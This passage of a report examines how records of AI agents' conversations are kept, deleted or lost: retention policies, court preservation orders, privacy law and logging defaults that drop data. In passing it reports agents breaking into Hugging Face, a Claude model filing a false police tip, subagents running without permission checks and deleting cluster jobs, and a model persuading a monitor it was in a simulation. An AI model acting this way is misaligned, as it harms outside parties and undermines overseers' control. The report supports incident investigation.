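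The rule affected organisations with zero data retention, whether they bought Claude directly or through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It changed nothing for consumers or most business customers, whose data Anthropic already kept. To use a covered model, an affected organisation had to turn on retention in the workspace where it used that model, but it could keep zero retention in its other workspaces and for older models. Customers on Microsoft's platform needed a separate subscription. Data retained from customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform stays in Amazon's or Google's cloud.

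Anthropic automatically deletes the retained conversations after 30 days unless an automated system has flagged them or the law requires the company to keep them. By default, no Anthropic employee can read them. A small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for instance when an automated system has flagged a conversation for potential harm. Anthropic records every such access in a tamper-proof log that the reviewers cannot suppress. Eligible customers can also supply their own encryption keys and receive logs of who looked at their data.

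In a risk report that Channel Insider quotes, Anthropic conceded that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". OpenAI soon offered those customers an alternative, Private Safety Processing, which it announced on 19 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

Like Anthropic, OpenAI says in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that serious risks may show only across several interactions. But in OpenAI's system, the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. Automated software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI a limited signal with the category and severity of the problem. OpenAI's staff do not see the content, even after an alert, unless the customer chooses to share it. OpenAI was also developing a version that would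 store the content on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer has.

OpenAI may, with written notice, exclude particular models from zero data retention for particular customers. It may then keep those customers' content in encrypted logs that its staff can review only if the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it.

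In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a service with a similar design, which lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of traffic and sends alerts to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Until the service is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for internal applications. Anthropic may withdraw that option, and it does not cover the Mythos models.

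Both designs let automated systems detect patterns across requests, but they change who has the evidence. The 2026 investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic depended on staff searching transcripts that the companies held. If customers control the storage, a provider that suspects a new kind of problem would have to ask each customer to search the records or share them. This may work well when an agent harms the customer, who then has the records and a strong reason to examine them, but it works less well when the customer is responsible for the harm.

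### How late the companies found their incidents

A record has to outlast the delay between an event and its discovery. It also has to last until someone suspends deletion, which may happen after the discovery.

OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face incident includes precursor activity on 8 May, 72 days before the alerts of 19 July. An agent had first written a file of its own to the package server on 20 April, 90 days before the alerts. Staff had noticed some of the activity earlier, so these figures measure how long OpenAI took to recognise a serious incident. The break-in itself began on 11 July, eight days before the alerts.

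If OpenAI had deleted these records after 30 days, its oldest record on 19 July would have dated from 19 June. Investigators would have had records of the break-in and the alert of 27 June, but not of the earlier activity that showed how the agents' behaviour had developed. If deletion had continued, the oldest record would have dated from 16 July when METR's researchers arrived for their third visit on 15 August. Every transcript of the break-in would have been gone, even though the company had discovered it before they were due for deletion.

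Anthropic's January incident took much longer to discover. Anthropic gives only the months, so the delay was at least 182 days (from 31 January to 1 August) and at most 242. A log with a 180-day limit would have deleted the record before anyone looked for it, as would a log that kept records for exactly six months, the minimum that the EU AI Act sets for some logs. The April incident, which Anthropic disclosed in July, went unnoticed for roughly three to four months.

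A Claude model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police after Anthropic had asked it to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model submitted the tip on 18 July, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), so it took at most 81 days to discover the submission. Two days after telling the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which lists submitting sensitive forms on real websites among four kinds of unintended action.

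| Event | Date | Discovery | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | From 11 July | OpenAI's alerts, 19 July | 8 |
| Precursor activity at OpenAI | 8 May | OpenAI's alerts, 19 July | 72 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 7 October | At most 81 |
| Earliest incident in Anthropic's July disclosure | April | Late July | About 80 to 120 |
| Fourth Anthropic incident | January | August | 182 to 242 |

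The Philadelphia case shows that records held by others can help. The police learned of the tip from Anthropic, then found it in the website's records. The site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. If the site had deleted its spam every month, the police would have had only Anthropic's account.

A 30-day limit would clearly have been too short for three of these five events, and possibly for the false tip as well. But these are few cases, and all come from two companies examining their own internal runs. Ordinary customer traffic may differ, because automated classifiers check much of it as it arrives and can probably catch familiar kinds of misuse within hours or days. The 30-day period in Anthropic's rule is for connecting requests while an attack is under way. It gives much less protection against problems nobody is looking for yet, such as the misplaced internet connections in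 Anthropic's tests.

### Incidents whose records expire first

The delays in the table also understate the true ones. If investigators can discover an incident only from its records, and those records last 30 days, then every delay they measure will be shorter than 30 days. A company could see that it found every known incident within a month and wrongly conclude that keeping records for a month was enough.

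A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that investigators discover incidents only by searching the records, and that discovery would take 90 days on average if the records were kept forever. Suppose also that an undiscovered incident has the same chance of being discovered each day, so the delays follow an exponential distribution. If *m* is the true average delay and *R* is the retention period, the share of incidents that investigators find is 1 − e^(−*R*/*m*). The average delay among those they find is *m* − *R*/(e^(*R*/*m*) − 1).

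| Retention period | Share of incidents found | Average delay among those found |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 28% | 14 days |
| 180 days | 86% | 62 days |
| 365 days | 98% | 84 days |

With 30-day retention, the company in this example misses almost three quarters of its incidents. The average delay before discovery in its records is 14 days, while the real average is 90. The 90-day figure is only an assumption, and there are too few incidents from 2026 to measure the real average. But whatever that average is, the recorded delay will be too short, because deletion always removes the incidents that take longest to discover.

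An incident from June 2026 that takes a year to discover can't appear in any figures before June 2027. Because agents have become much more widely used only recently, a large share of the incidents that take a long time to discover may not have been found yet.

Some incidents come to light without the provider's records. A victim may notice an intrusion, as Hugging Face did, or an employee may find that an agent has deleted a database. If the records have expired, though, the incident can be impossible to explain. An organisation that keeps its logs for one month and hears of a problem after four months will know what damage it suffered but have little chance of learning the cause.

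### What longer retention would cost

Storage is expensive enough to matter for some logging methods, but a compact transcript costs very little to store. If an agent program calls the model 200 times in a session, and each call adds 5,000 tokens to the message list, the finished transcript contains 200 × 5,000 = 1 million tokens. At roughly four characters a token, that is about 4 megabytes of text.

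Software that logs the full input of every call stores far more, because the agent program resends the whole list each time. The first call contains 5,000 tokens, the second 10,000, and the 200th and last 1 million. The total is 5,000 × (200 × 201 ÷ 2), or about 100 million tokens. That takes up 400 megabytes, and 99 per cent of it is repetition.

The next table applies this to a company that runs 10,000 such sessions a day and keeps each one for 180 days. Storage is priced at 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, about what large cloud companies have long charged for standard storage.

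| | Each message stored once | Full input stored at every call |
|---|---|---|
| One session | 4 megabytes | 400 megabytes |
| All sessions from 180 days | 7.2 terabytes | 720 terabytes |
| Monthly bill once the store is full | About $166 | About $16,600 |
| Cost of keeping one session for 180 days | About 0.05 cents | About 5 cents |

The company pays about $2,000 a year to keep the compact records of 1.8 million sessions available. Even if storage cost ten times as much, the bill would stay below $1,700 a month. Running the agents costs far more. The model processes about 100 million input tokens in one session, so if its provider charged only ten cents per million, the session would cost $10 to run. That is more than 180 times the cost of storing even the repetitive log for 180 days.

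The calculation leaves out several expenses. A browsing agent that saves a half-megabyte screenshot at every call would add 100 megabytes to each session and about $4,100 to the monthly bill. Companies also pay to make logs searchable. If a monitoring service charges an assumed 50 cents for each gigabyte it takes in, the compact records would cost $600 a month and the repetitive ones $60,000. A $60,000 bill gives an engineer a good reason to shorten the retention period, though removing the repetition would save more.

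Many agent programs shorten the message list when it grows too long, by dropping old messages or replacing them with a summary. The model then no longer sees everything in the transcript. A log that stores each message only once must therefore also record every removal and summary. Without these entries, an investigator could wrongly conclude that the model ignored an instruction that the agent program had deleted from its input.

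Cost is therefore a weak reason to delete text records after 30 days. It does not seem to have worried the customers who objected to Anthropic's rule either. More than 100 of them helped design the replacement, which Anthropic provides free, though customers who choose to store the data in their own cloud accounts must pay for storing, reading and moving it. According to Anthropic, the objecting customers wanted control over where the records were kept and who could read them.

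## Why do privacy law and customers press for deletion?

Business customers want control over deletion partly because the law holds them responsible for the people named in their records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, and conversations with an AI system often include it. If a clinic uses a model to draft letters to patients, the clinic is normally the controller, the organisation that decides what the data is for. The provider is a processor, which may handle the data only on the clinic's instructions. The clinic has to answer to its patients if the provider keeps the letters too long, so it has good reason to insist on a short retention period or zero data retention.

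### What the GDPR requires of a log

Two of the GDPR's principles limit what personal data logs can hold and for how long. Data minimisation limits personal data to what an organisation needs for a stated purpose. Storage limitation lets the organisation keep that data in a form that identifies people for only as long as the purpose requires. Neither principle sets a number of days, so the organisation chooses the period and has to be able to justify it. A regulator that disagrees can fine it up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

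How much of a conversation log an organisation can justify keeping depends on what the log is for. Billing requires an account number and a count of tokens, but none of the text. Engineers fixing a fault may need the full text of the failed sessions for a few weeks. Spotting an attack spread over many requests, Anthropic's reason for its 30-day rule, requires text from a great many customers who have done nothing wrong. Keeping logs to investigate incidents that nobody has discovered yet is the hardest to justify, because the provider can't say which conversations it will need, or when.

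The principles sometimes support keeping data. The GDPR requires data to be adequate for its purpose as well as limited to it, and a security log with too little detail to explain a break-in is arguably inadequate. Organisations must also report most breaches of personal data to a regulator within 72 hours of learning of them and describe the data involved, which is difficult without logs.

People can ask an organisation to erase their data, for example when it no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. The organisation normally has a month to respond. It can refuse if EU or national law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs the data to bring or defend a legal claim. Other exceptions protect free expression, public health, archives and research. A provider preparing a claim against a fraudster can therefore refuse to erase the fraudster's chats. It would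 have trouble using the same exception to justify keeping every chat just because any of them might matter in court one day.

Some of the people with these rights have never used the system. If a user asks for advice about a colleague's depression, the colleague has rights over that text too, and the GDPR gives health information extra protection. The provider may not be able to find the text, because it is stored under the user's account and may not contain the colleague's full name.

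### Why a complete log is dangerous

A hospital might keep diagnoses, staff passwords and legal correspondence in three separate systems, each with its own access rules. If an AI agent uses all three, everything it reads is copied into a single transcript. Anyone who can open the transcript can read all of it, and if it includes a password, they may also be able to get into the original systems.

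In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had left a database open to anyone on the internet. It contained more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. A company can replace a leaked key in minutes, but it can't make a leaked medical history private again. Longer retention increases the damage from a leak. If traffic is steady, a provider that keeps chats for 180 days exposes six times as many in a breach as one that keeps them for 30.

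Businesses worry about their own secrets too, such as source code and merger plans, which the GDPR doesn't protect unless they contain personal data. Thieves may obtain a log, and a court can also order a company to keep it and hand it over, as happened to OpenAI in 2025.

### The order to stop deleting chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, alleging that they had used millions of its articles without permission to build AI models. Other publishers later brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to show how often it reproduced their articles for users.

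American courts expect a company in this position to impose a legal hold. The publishers set out the rules in a motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026). A company must suspend routine deletion once it knows, or should know, that its records may be relevant to a lawsuit. If it loses records that it should have kept, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. If it meant to deprive the other side of them, the court can tell the jury to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company.

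OpenAI kept deleting chats, and in January 2025 the publishers asked the court to intervene. In *Order*, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang (2025) recounts that she at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She instead asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May the company still had not told her whether it would do so without an order. On 13 May she directed it to keep all output data that it would otherwise delete, even data it would delete because of a user's request or a privacy law.

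OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider. It argued that the deleted conversations would add nothing useful to the tens of billions it already held, and that the publishers were asking the court to disregard users' privacy on the basis of speculation. The publishers questioned whether the deleted chats were like the others. Three days after her first order, Wang (2025) issued a second *Order* declining to change it. She repeated her January example of a user who gets round the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. If many users did this, even a very large sample of the remaining chats would understate the copying.

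The order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and API customers without zero data retention, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans. In *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*, the software developer Simon Willison called the order a massive competitive disadvantage for OpenAI, because paying API customers could move to a provider it did not cover. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that conversations with an AI should be protected like those with a lawyer or doctor.

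Some users tried to join the case to protect their chats. According to TechRound, a British technology news site, Wang denied their motions because the users were not parties to the lawsuit. This left OpenAI to defend their privacy, although it also had its own interest in keeping the logs from the publishers.

The two sides agreed to end the duty, and on 9 October Wang signed an order that released OpenAI from it as of 26 September, 136 days after the duty began. OpenAI could return to its normal deletion schedule but had to keep most of the data it had already saved. OpenAI says this is limited user data from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team can open. The data probably begins in April because chats that users deleted in the 30 days before the order had not yet been erased. OpenAI also preserved data linked to more than 90 website domains that the publishers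 had flagged, and it must discuss in good faith any domains they add.

The agreement excludes requests made from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, probably because of the GDPR. Under that regulation, a company can refuse to erase data that it is legally required to keep, but only if the requirement comes from EU or member state law, so an American order doesn't qualify. OpenAI could have relied on the exception for legal claims, but it would have had to argue that a lawsuit between American companies made it necessary to keep the chats of millions of Europeans.

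### The fight over 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read a sample of the chats that OpenAI had kept. They asked for 120 million chats from December 2022 to November 2024, but accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. OpenAI then declined to hand over the whole sample. It proposed to search the sample for conversations involving the publishers' work and produce only those, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In a letter of 12 November 2025, the News Plaintiffs (2025) called OpenAI's concern for privacy a pretext.

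Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chats after removing identifying details. OpenAI (2025) took its objections to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who rejected them on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reported that Stein found Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the chats. Stein thought the privacy interest was weaker than in an earlier wiretap case that OpenAI had cited, because users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and the company kept them in the normal course of business.

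By then OpenAI had delivered a version of the sample in which an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. Wang put the number of logs at 15.4 million, an average of over 1,200 redactions per log. At a hearing on 15 January she called the data "unusable", and a week later OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions.

In March the judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, from before it installed a filter against reproducing protected text. She postponed a decision on sanctions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Most of the 88 million logs came from a set of 78 million chats. The publishers say that OpenAI had removed personal details from that set by June 2023, before the lawsuit began, and didn't tell them.

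On 9 July the publishers filed their motion for sanctions against OpenAI (ABC News, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). They allege that OpenAI misled the court about its ability to search its logs, kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order, and replaced 10 per cent of the chats chosen for the sample. According to the motion, about 5 per cent were lost to deletion and 731,402 chats, or 3.7 per cent, to a processing error, which adds up to slightly less than 10 per cent. The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury that the company deleted billions of logs.

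OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid proving their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI maintains that it complied with the order to produce the 20 million chats and accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's own use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's chronology, which runs to 30 October 2026, mentions no decision on sanctions. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reported on 2 November that the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide major issues without a trial.

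### Deletion promises and lost evidence

OpenAI's promise to delete chats within 30 days had always had an exception for data it was legally required to keep. Few users probably expected that exception to apply to everyone at once because of a dispute over newspaper articles. Zero data retention proved more reliable, so a company that wants to be sure nobody can obtain its conversations will prefer it to a promise of later deletion.

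The legal hold came late for the publishers, nearly 17 months after the lawsuit. They say that OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs and billions of consumer chats after they sued, and the order could not restore them. A hold on a suitable sample in January 2024 might have served the publishers better than the blanket order of 2025, and would have affected far fewer people.

An organisation can satisfy a rule about retention periods while storing its records in a form that an investigator can't use in practice. OpenAI keeps recent chats in searchable tables for about 30 days, then deletes or compresses them. The publishers say it compressed tens of billions of logs on at least 24 occasions, which made them unsearchable. OpenAI told the court that retrieving them would be slow and expensive.

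### The cases for longer and shorter retention

The best argument for longer retention is that some incidents take months to discover, as Anthropic's January incident did. Many come to light because a person complains, not because a monitor raises an alert. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. The study covered all kinds of production incidents, not specifically harm by agents. Still, a provider that keeps only what its classifiers flag will often have no records to show a person who complains after 30 days.

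Records can also protect the people they describe. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a person should be able to contest what an agent did with the authority they gave it. An employee whose agent wired money to the wrong account may need the transcript to show that their request was proper.

Shorter retention protects far more people than longer retention does. If one session in a million leads to an investigation, a provider has to store 999,999 others to have that one, and each is exposed to thieves, curious staff and lawyers for as long as it exists. A provider's promised safeguards may not bind a court, and the chats in the 20 million sample came from people who had no part in the lawsuit. Even without a breach, users who expect others to read their conversations may stop asking about an illness or an abusive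 partner.

Long retention could reduce the evidence available, because customers who object can run an open-weight model on their own machines, leaving the provider with no records of that use. Anthropic changed course after its 30-day rule, which suggests that customer pressure works. Nobody has published figures on how many customers leave over retention, so it is hard to judge how long a provider could keep logs without driving customers away.

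The two sides disagree less if they consider each kind of record separately. In the internal test runs behind most of the 2026 evidence, the "user" was usually test software. The transcripts can contain stolen credentials or other people's data, which the companies need to protect, but they include few private conversations. Privacy is therefore a poor reason to delete them after a month, though a much better reason to delete a consumer's chats about their health. Transcripts from customers' agents are the hard case because they combine actions that investigators need to see with private material that the agents read along the way.

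### Ways to keep less than everything

Several techniques reduce the privacy risk while keeping some of the evidence. The table compares what an investigator and a thief could still learn from the logs under each one.

| Technique | Can an investigator read the exact words? | What does a thief who copies the log get? |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Except where masked | Whatever the redaction tool missed |
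| Pseudonyms | Yes | The full text, without account names |
| Summaries | No | The gist |
| Fingerprints | No, but can check someone else's copy | Nothing readable, though short entries can be guessed |
| Customer-held keys | Only with the customer's help | Encrypted text |
| Destroying a key | Until someone destroys it | Encrypted text |
| Restricted access | Yes | Everything, if the thief gets past the controls |

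**Redaction** software finds and masks names, addresses, passwords and similar details. An investigator can still follow what an agent did and in what order, but can't make connections that depend on the masked details. The publishers complain that even the second version of their sample masked their own names and web domains, which they needed to search for. Masking can also remove too little. If a tool removes a woman's name from a chat but leaves her husband's remark that she is the town's mayor, anyone can work out who she is. Redaction works best on passwords and keys, because investigators seldom need to read them.

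**Pseudonyms** replace each user's name or account with a code. If the same person always gets the same code, an investigator can connect their sessions and notice an attack spread over several weeks. The person's identity is lost unless the organisation keeps a separate table that links codes to names. The GDPR still treats the log as personal data for an organisation that has this table.

People can often be identified from what they typed, even when a log leaves out their names. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters from the New York Times soon identified one woman from her searches for people with her surname and for services in her town. People usually tell a chatbot more than they type into a search box, so chats are probably easier to trace to a person.

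Records with no text can be just as revealing. In 2008, Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov studied film ratings that Netflix had released without names. They showed that eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and their dates to within two weeks were enough to pick out 99 per cent of the subscribers in the data. An attacker would need to know those ratings from another source. Identifying someone from an agent's log of times and tool calls also requires outside knowledge, which a colleague or employer may well have. Sidhu and colleagues cite more recent research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data, and list the conflict between monitoring and privacy as an open problem.

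**Summaries** show what a session was about, which tools the agent used and how the session ended. They omit the exact wording, which matters a great deal if an ambiguous request or an instruction hidden in a web page caused the problem. The software also has to select what to keep before anyone knows that something went wrong. Anthropic's monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation, and a model writing summaries could easily have recorded that claim as fact. A list of actions and results, copied without interpretation, would be safer evidence than a prose summary.

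**Fingerprints** are short codes that software calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing one character gives a different one. If a user supplies a copy of a conversation, the provider can check it against the stored fingerprint without having kept the words. An investigator without a copy learns almost nothing about the content from the fingerprint, and can't search stored fingerprints for an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

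Fingerprints work particularly well for long random secrets. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations partly through matching credentials. They could have matched fingerprints instead, without either company storing the credentials in readable form. Fingerprints protect short or predictable entries less well. A ten-digit phone number has 10 billion possible values, so a computer that tries a billion a second can recover it from a plain fingerprint within ten seconds. Mixing in a secret key prevents this, but two organisations then have to share the key before they can compare their records.

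**Customer-held encryption keys** let the provider store a log that only the customer can open. If the customer cooperates, an investigator may learn everything in the log. Without the key, the provider can still see when requests arrived and how large they were, which may be enough to show that an agent was active but not what it did. Splitting the key among the customer, the provider and an outside body, so that any two of them can open the log, can solve the problem of an uncooperative customer or a lost key. But the customer can then no longer block access on its own, which may be why it wanted the key.

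**Destroying a key** can delete data that is hard to delete directly. The organisation encrypts each user's records with a separate key and destroys that key when the user asks for erasure. Every encrypted copy then becomes permanently unreadable, including those on backup tapes. The US standards agency NIST accepts this method for wiping storage devices. Because the encrypted entries can stay in place, the log's hash chain remains intact and an investigator can still see that records existed, and when. A legal hold is also simpler, since the organisation only has to stop destroying keys and keep the encrypted records. But the method doesn't erase text that someone copied out of the log beforehand. If OpenAI had used it, destroying a user's key would not have erased that user's chats from the separate set of 78 million.

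**Restricted and logged access** preserves all the evidence. The organisation keeps the full text, limits who can open it and records each access, as Anthropic does under its 30-day rule. This reduces casual snooping, but a court can still demand the text and a skilled intruder can still steal it.

Strict controls also slow honest investigators. In the same lawsuit, OpenAI let the publishers inspect its training data only on laptops it supplied, in one room in San Francisco. The publishers reported nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and later said that OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results from one machine. OpenAI replied that a change the Times had requested wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, and that the searches only needed to be run again.

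These techniques work better in combination. For a customer's agent, a provider could fingerprint passwords as it writes the log, keep a plain list of actions for a year, and encrypt the full text under a key that it destroys sooner unless a legal hold applies. An investigator who arrived after eight months would know what the agent had done and could verify any copy of the text the customer had kept, but might never learn why the agent did it.

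## How do records go missing in ordinary operation?

Many records disappear without anyone deciding to delete them. A queue fills up, a relay stops retrying a batch, a file reaches its size limit, or an engineer sets a flag without knowing its side effect. In most of these cases the software is working as documented, with its default settings.

Many of those settings come from OpenTelemetry, the common open standard for monitoring data. A developer adds an OpenTelemetry library to the agent program, and the library creates spans and sends them in batches. The spans usually go first to a Collector, a separate relay program, which forwards them to the database where engineers search them.

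### Records that nobody writes

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI advise library authors not to capture prompts, outputs or system instructions unless the deployer asks for them. By default, the record of a model call, known as a span, includes the model's name, the call's duration and the number of tokens used, but none of the text. Claude Code can export monitoring data in this format, and by default it records the length of a user's prompt but not the words. These defaults protect privacy, but a deployer may not notice that the text is missing until after an incident, because a dashboard full of model calls looks like a complete record. If the deployer also has zero data retention, the only text left may be the transcript on the machine that ran the agent.

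The library sends a span only when the operation it describes has ended, so a tool call that is still running when the program crashes leaves no span. For example, a command that shuts down the agent's own machine can be the only command without one. Developers can avoid this gap by also writing a log record before each tool call starts and storing it somewhere that survives the crash.

A misconfigured relay can also discard everything it receives. Grafana's monitoring software includes a version of the Collector, and its documentation describes a batching component with separate lists of destinations for logs, metrics and traces (sets of linked spans). All three lists are optional and empty by default, and the component drops data that has no destination. An engineer who fills in the list for traces but forgets the one for logs will see spans arrive normally while the component drops every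 log record.

Sometimes logging covers most of an organisation but misses one person or one route of access. In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a fault that had let its Copilot assistant use files without leaving the usual entry in the audit log. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a more serious case, which a security blogger retells in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start subagents with their permission checks turned off, and Anthropic's monitoring did not cover the subagents either. One subagent deleted a large number of jobs, and staff discovered the agents only because of the damage.

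Anthropic believes that the subagent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but says it can't confirm this because it has no monitoring record to check. The state of the cluster afterward showed what the subagent had deleted, but it would have been the same whether the deletion was accidental or deliberate.

### Records cut short

OpenTelemetry limits each span to 128 attributes, the named pieces of information attached to it. Some libraries store a conversation as two attributes per message, one for the speaker and one for the text, so a span runs out of room before the 64th message. The span includes a count of the attributes that the library dropped. OpenTelemetry doesn't limit the length of each attribute by default, but a deployer can set a limit, and the library then cuts off any text beyond it.

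Other programs on the route also limit the length of log entries, and many of these limits date from when an entry was a line or two of text. The widely used Linux logging program rsyslog truncates messages at 8 kilobytes by default. At four characters a token, that is about 2,000 tokens, so a 5,000-token prompt would lose more than half its text. Software that runs containers commonly splits any output line longer than 16 kilobytes into pieces. Splitting loses no text, but a search will miss a phrase that crosses a boundary unless a later program joins the pieces.

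Truncation usually keeps the beginning of a record, and the beginning of an agent's prompt is often its least useful part. It contains the system prompt and the oldest messages, which are much the same in every record of the session, while the newest tool result or request comes at the end. If a web page with hidden instructions arrives at step 40, a log that keeps only the first 8 kilobytes of each prompt may contain 40 near-identical copies of the system prompt and none of the page's text.

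An oversized record can also cause other records to be lost. Collectors often receive batches through gRPC, a common protocol for communication between programs, which by default refuses messages larger than about 4 megabytes. Three prompts of 400,000 tokens each come to about 4.8 megabytes, so a batch that contains them is too big. The sender normally doesn't retry after the refusal and discards the whole batch, including any small spans in it. With default settings, a deployer that turns on prompt capture to get better evidence may therefore lose spans that would otherwise have arrived.

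### When the queue fills up

By default, the OpenTelemetry library queues up to 2,048 finished spans. It sends up to 512 at a time, either when that many are waiting or after five seconds, and each attempt times out after 30 seconds.

Suppose a program produces 200 spans a second and its exporter, the part that sends the batches, can't reach the Collector for 45 seconds. The queue holds 2,048 spans, so it fills in 10.24 seconds. The program creates 9,000 spans during the outage, and the library discards the 6,952 that don't fit, or 77 per cent.

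More generally, if a program produces *r* spans per second, the outage lasts *T* seconds and the queue holds *Q* spans, then *rT* − *Q* spans are lost whenever *rT* is larger than *Q*. This holds if the rate is steady, the queue is empty when the outage begins, and the program keeps running. The exporter must also work faster than new spans arrive once the connection returns, because otherwise the queue stays full and the losses continue. The formula leaves out the batch of up to 512 spans that the exporter may be holding when the connection fails, which could change the total by a few hundred.

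A larger queue helps only up to a point. OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance* recommends a queue of 4,096 to 8,192 spans for production systems. The table shows the loss in the same 45-second outage at different rates.

| Spans per second | Spans created | Lost, queue of 2,048 | Lost, queue of 4,096 | Lost, queue of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 9,000 | 6,952 | 4,904 | 808 |
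| 1,000 | 45,000 | 42,952 | 40,904 | 36,808 |

A single agent on a laptop is unlikely to overflow its queue, because filling it at two spans a second would take 17 minutes. The risk is greater on a shared server, where a hundred such agents running in one program would together produce 200 spans a second. An outage there removes records from all hundred sessions at once.

Engineers can't enlarge the queue indefinitely because it uses the agent program's memory. If each span includes a prompt of 100,000 tokens, or about 400 kilobytes, a full queue of 8,192 spans needs 3.3 gigabytes. A program that runs out of memory crashes and loses the whole queue.

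The programming language determines which spans survive. OpenTelemetry's Go library drops new spans when the queue is full, so the spans that remain in the example are from the first ten seconds of the outage. The Python library drops the oldest spans instead, which leaves those from the last ten seconds. An investigator who doesn't know which library the agent used could mistake the edge of the gap for the moment the agent started or stopped working.

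The Go library has a setting that makes the program wait for space instead of discarding spans. With this setting, the agent stalls when monitoring fails, which brings the system closer to fail-closed. Few companies would accept such stalls in a customer service agent, but they may be reasonable for an agent that can move money.

A crash usually destroys fewer spans than a long outage does. At 200 spans a second, the library sends a batch about every 2.6 seconds, so if the connection is working, a crash destroys at most about 512 spans. The Collector has its own batching stage, which sends a batch after 200 milliseconds or 8,192 items, whichever comes first, according to Splunk's *OpenTelemetry Collector Processors*. At this rate, the time limit comes first, so the stage holds only about 40 spans when it fails.

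### Relays that give up

After its batching stage, the Collector has another queue, which holds up to 1,000 batches in memory by default. If the database stops responding, the Collector retries each batch at growing intervals and discards it after five minutes. An hour of database maintenance can therefore lose most of an hour of records, even though the agent, its library and the Collector all kept working. Engineers can extend the five-minute limit or store the queue on disk, where it would also survive a restart, but neither is the default.

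Relays that copy records from files have a different weakness. One of Theodoro's relays skipped lines of an access log because of two defaults: the Collector's file reader starts at the end of a file, and it stores its position only in memory. When it restarts, it goes to the new end of the file and skips any lines added since its last read. Investigators can still recover those lines from the original file on the server until rotation deletes it, but nothing in the central database would show that they were missing.

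Theodoro used two sources of agent actions that numbered their actions with separate software, but one relay carried the spans from both sources and another carried their access logs. This arrangement is common because companies would rather maintain two relays than twenty, but it means that logs that look independent can fail together. When both relays went down for 15 to 45 seconds, an average of 6.8 per cent of a run's actions were missing from every log.

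Microsoft's cloud had a much larger failure of this kind from 2 to 19 September 2024, when customers received incomplete logs from several services. These included Entra, which records who signs in to an organisation's accounts, and Sentinel, which security teams use to spot intrusions. Microsoft traced the problem to the internal program that collected logs on its servers and uploaded them. While fixing a limit in its logging service, the company had introduced a bug that gradually stopped this program from uploading. The program kept collecting records and saved them to a cache on the local disk.

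Restarting the program cleared the blockage, and it then uploaded whatever was in the cache. But the cache had a size limit. On some machines it filled up before anyone restarted the program, and the program overwrote the oldest records, which Microsoft could not recover. This was the same overflow as in the worked example, except that it took days and happened on disk instead of in memory. Microsoft said the fault was not related to a security breach. Still, if an intruder used a customer's account during those weeks, the customer might have had no sign-in record of it.

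### The Linux audit queue

Linux, the operating system most agents run on, has an audit system that can record every command a program starts and every file it opens. The kernel, the core of the operating system, produces these records without relying on the agent program, so they are valuable when the agent's own transcript is incomplete or misleading.

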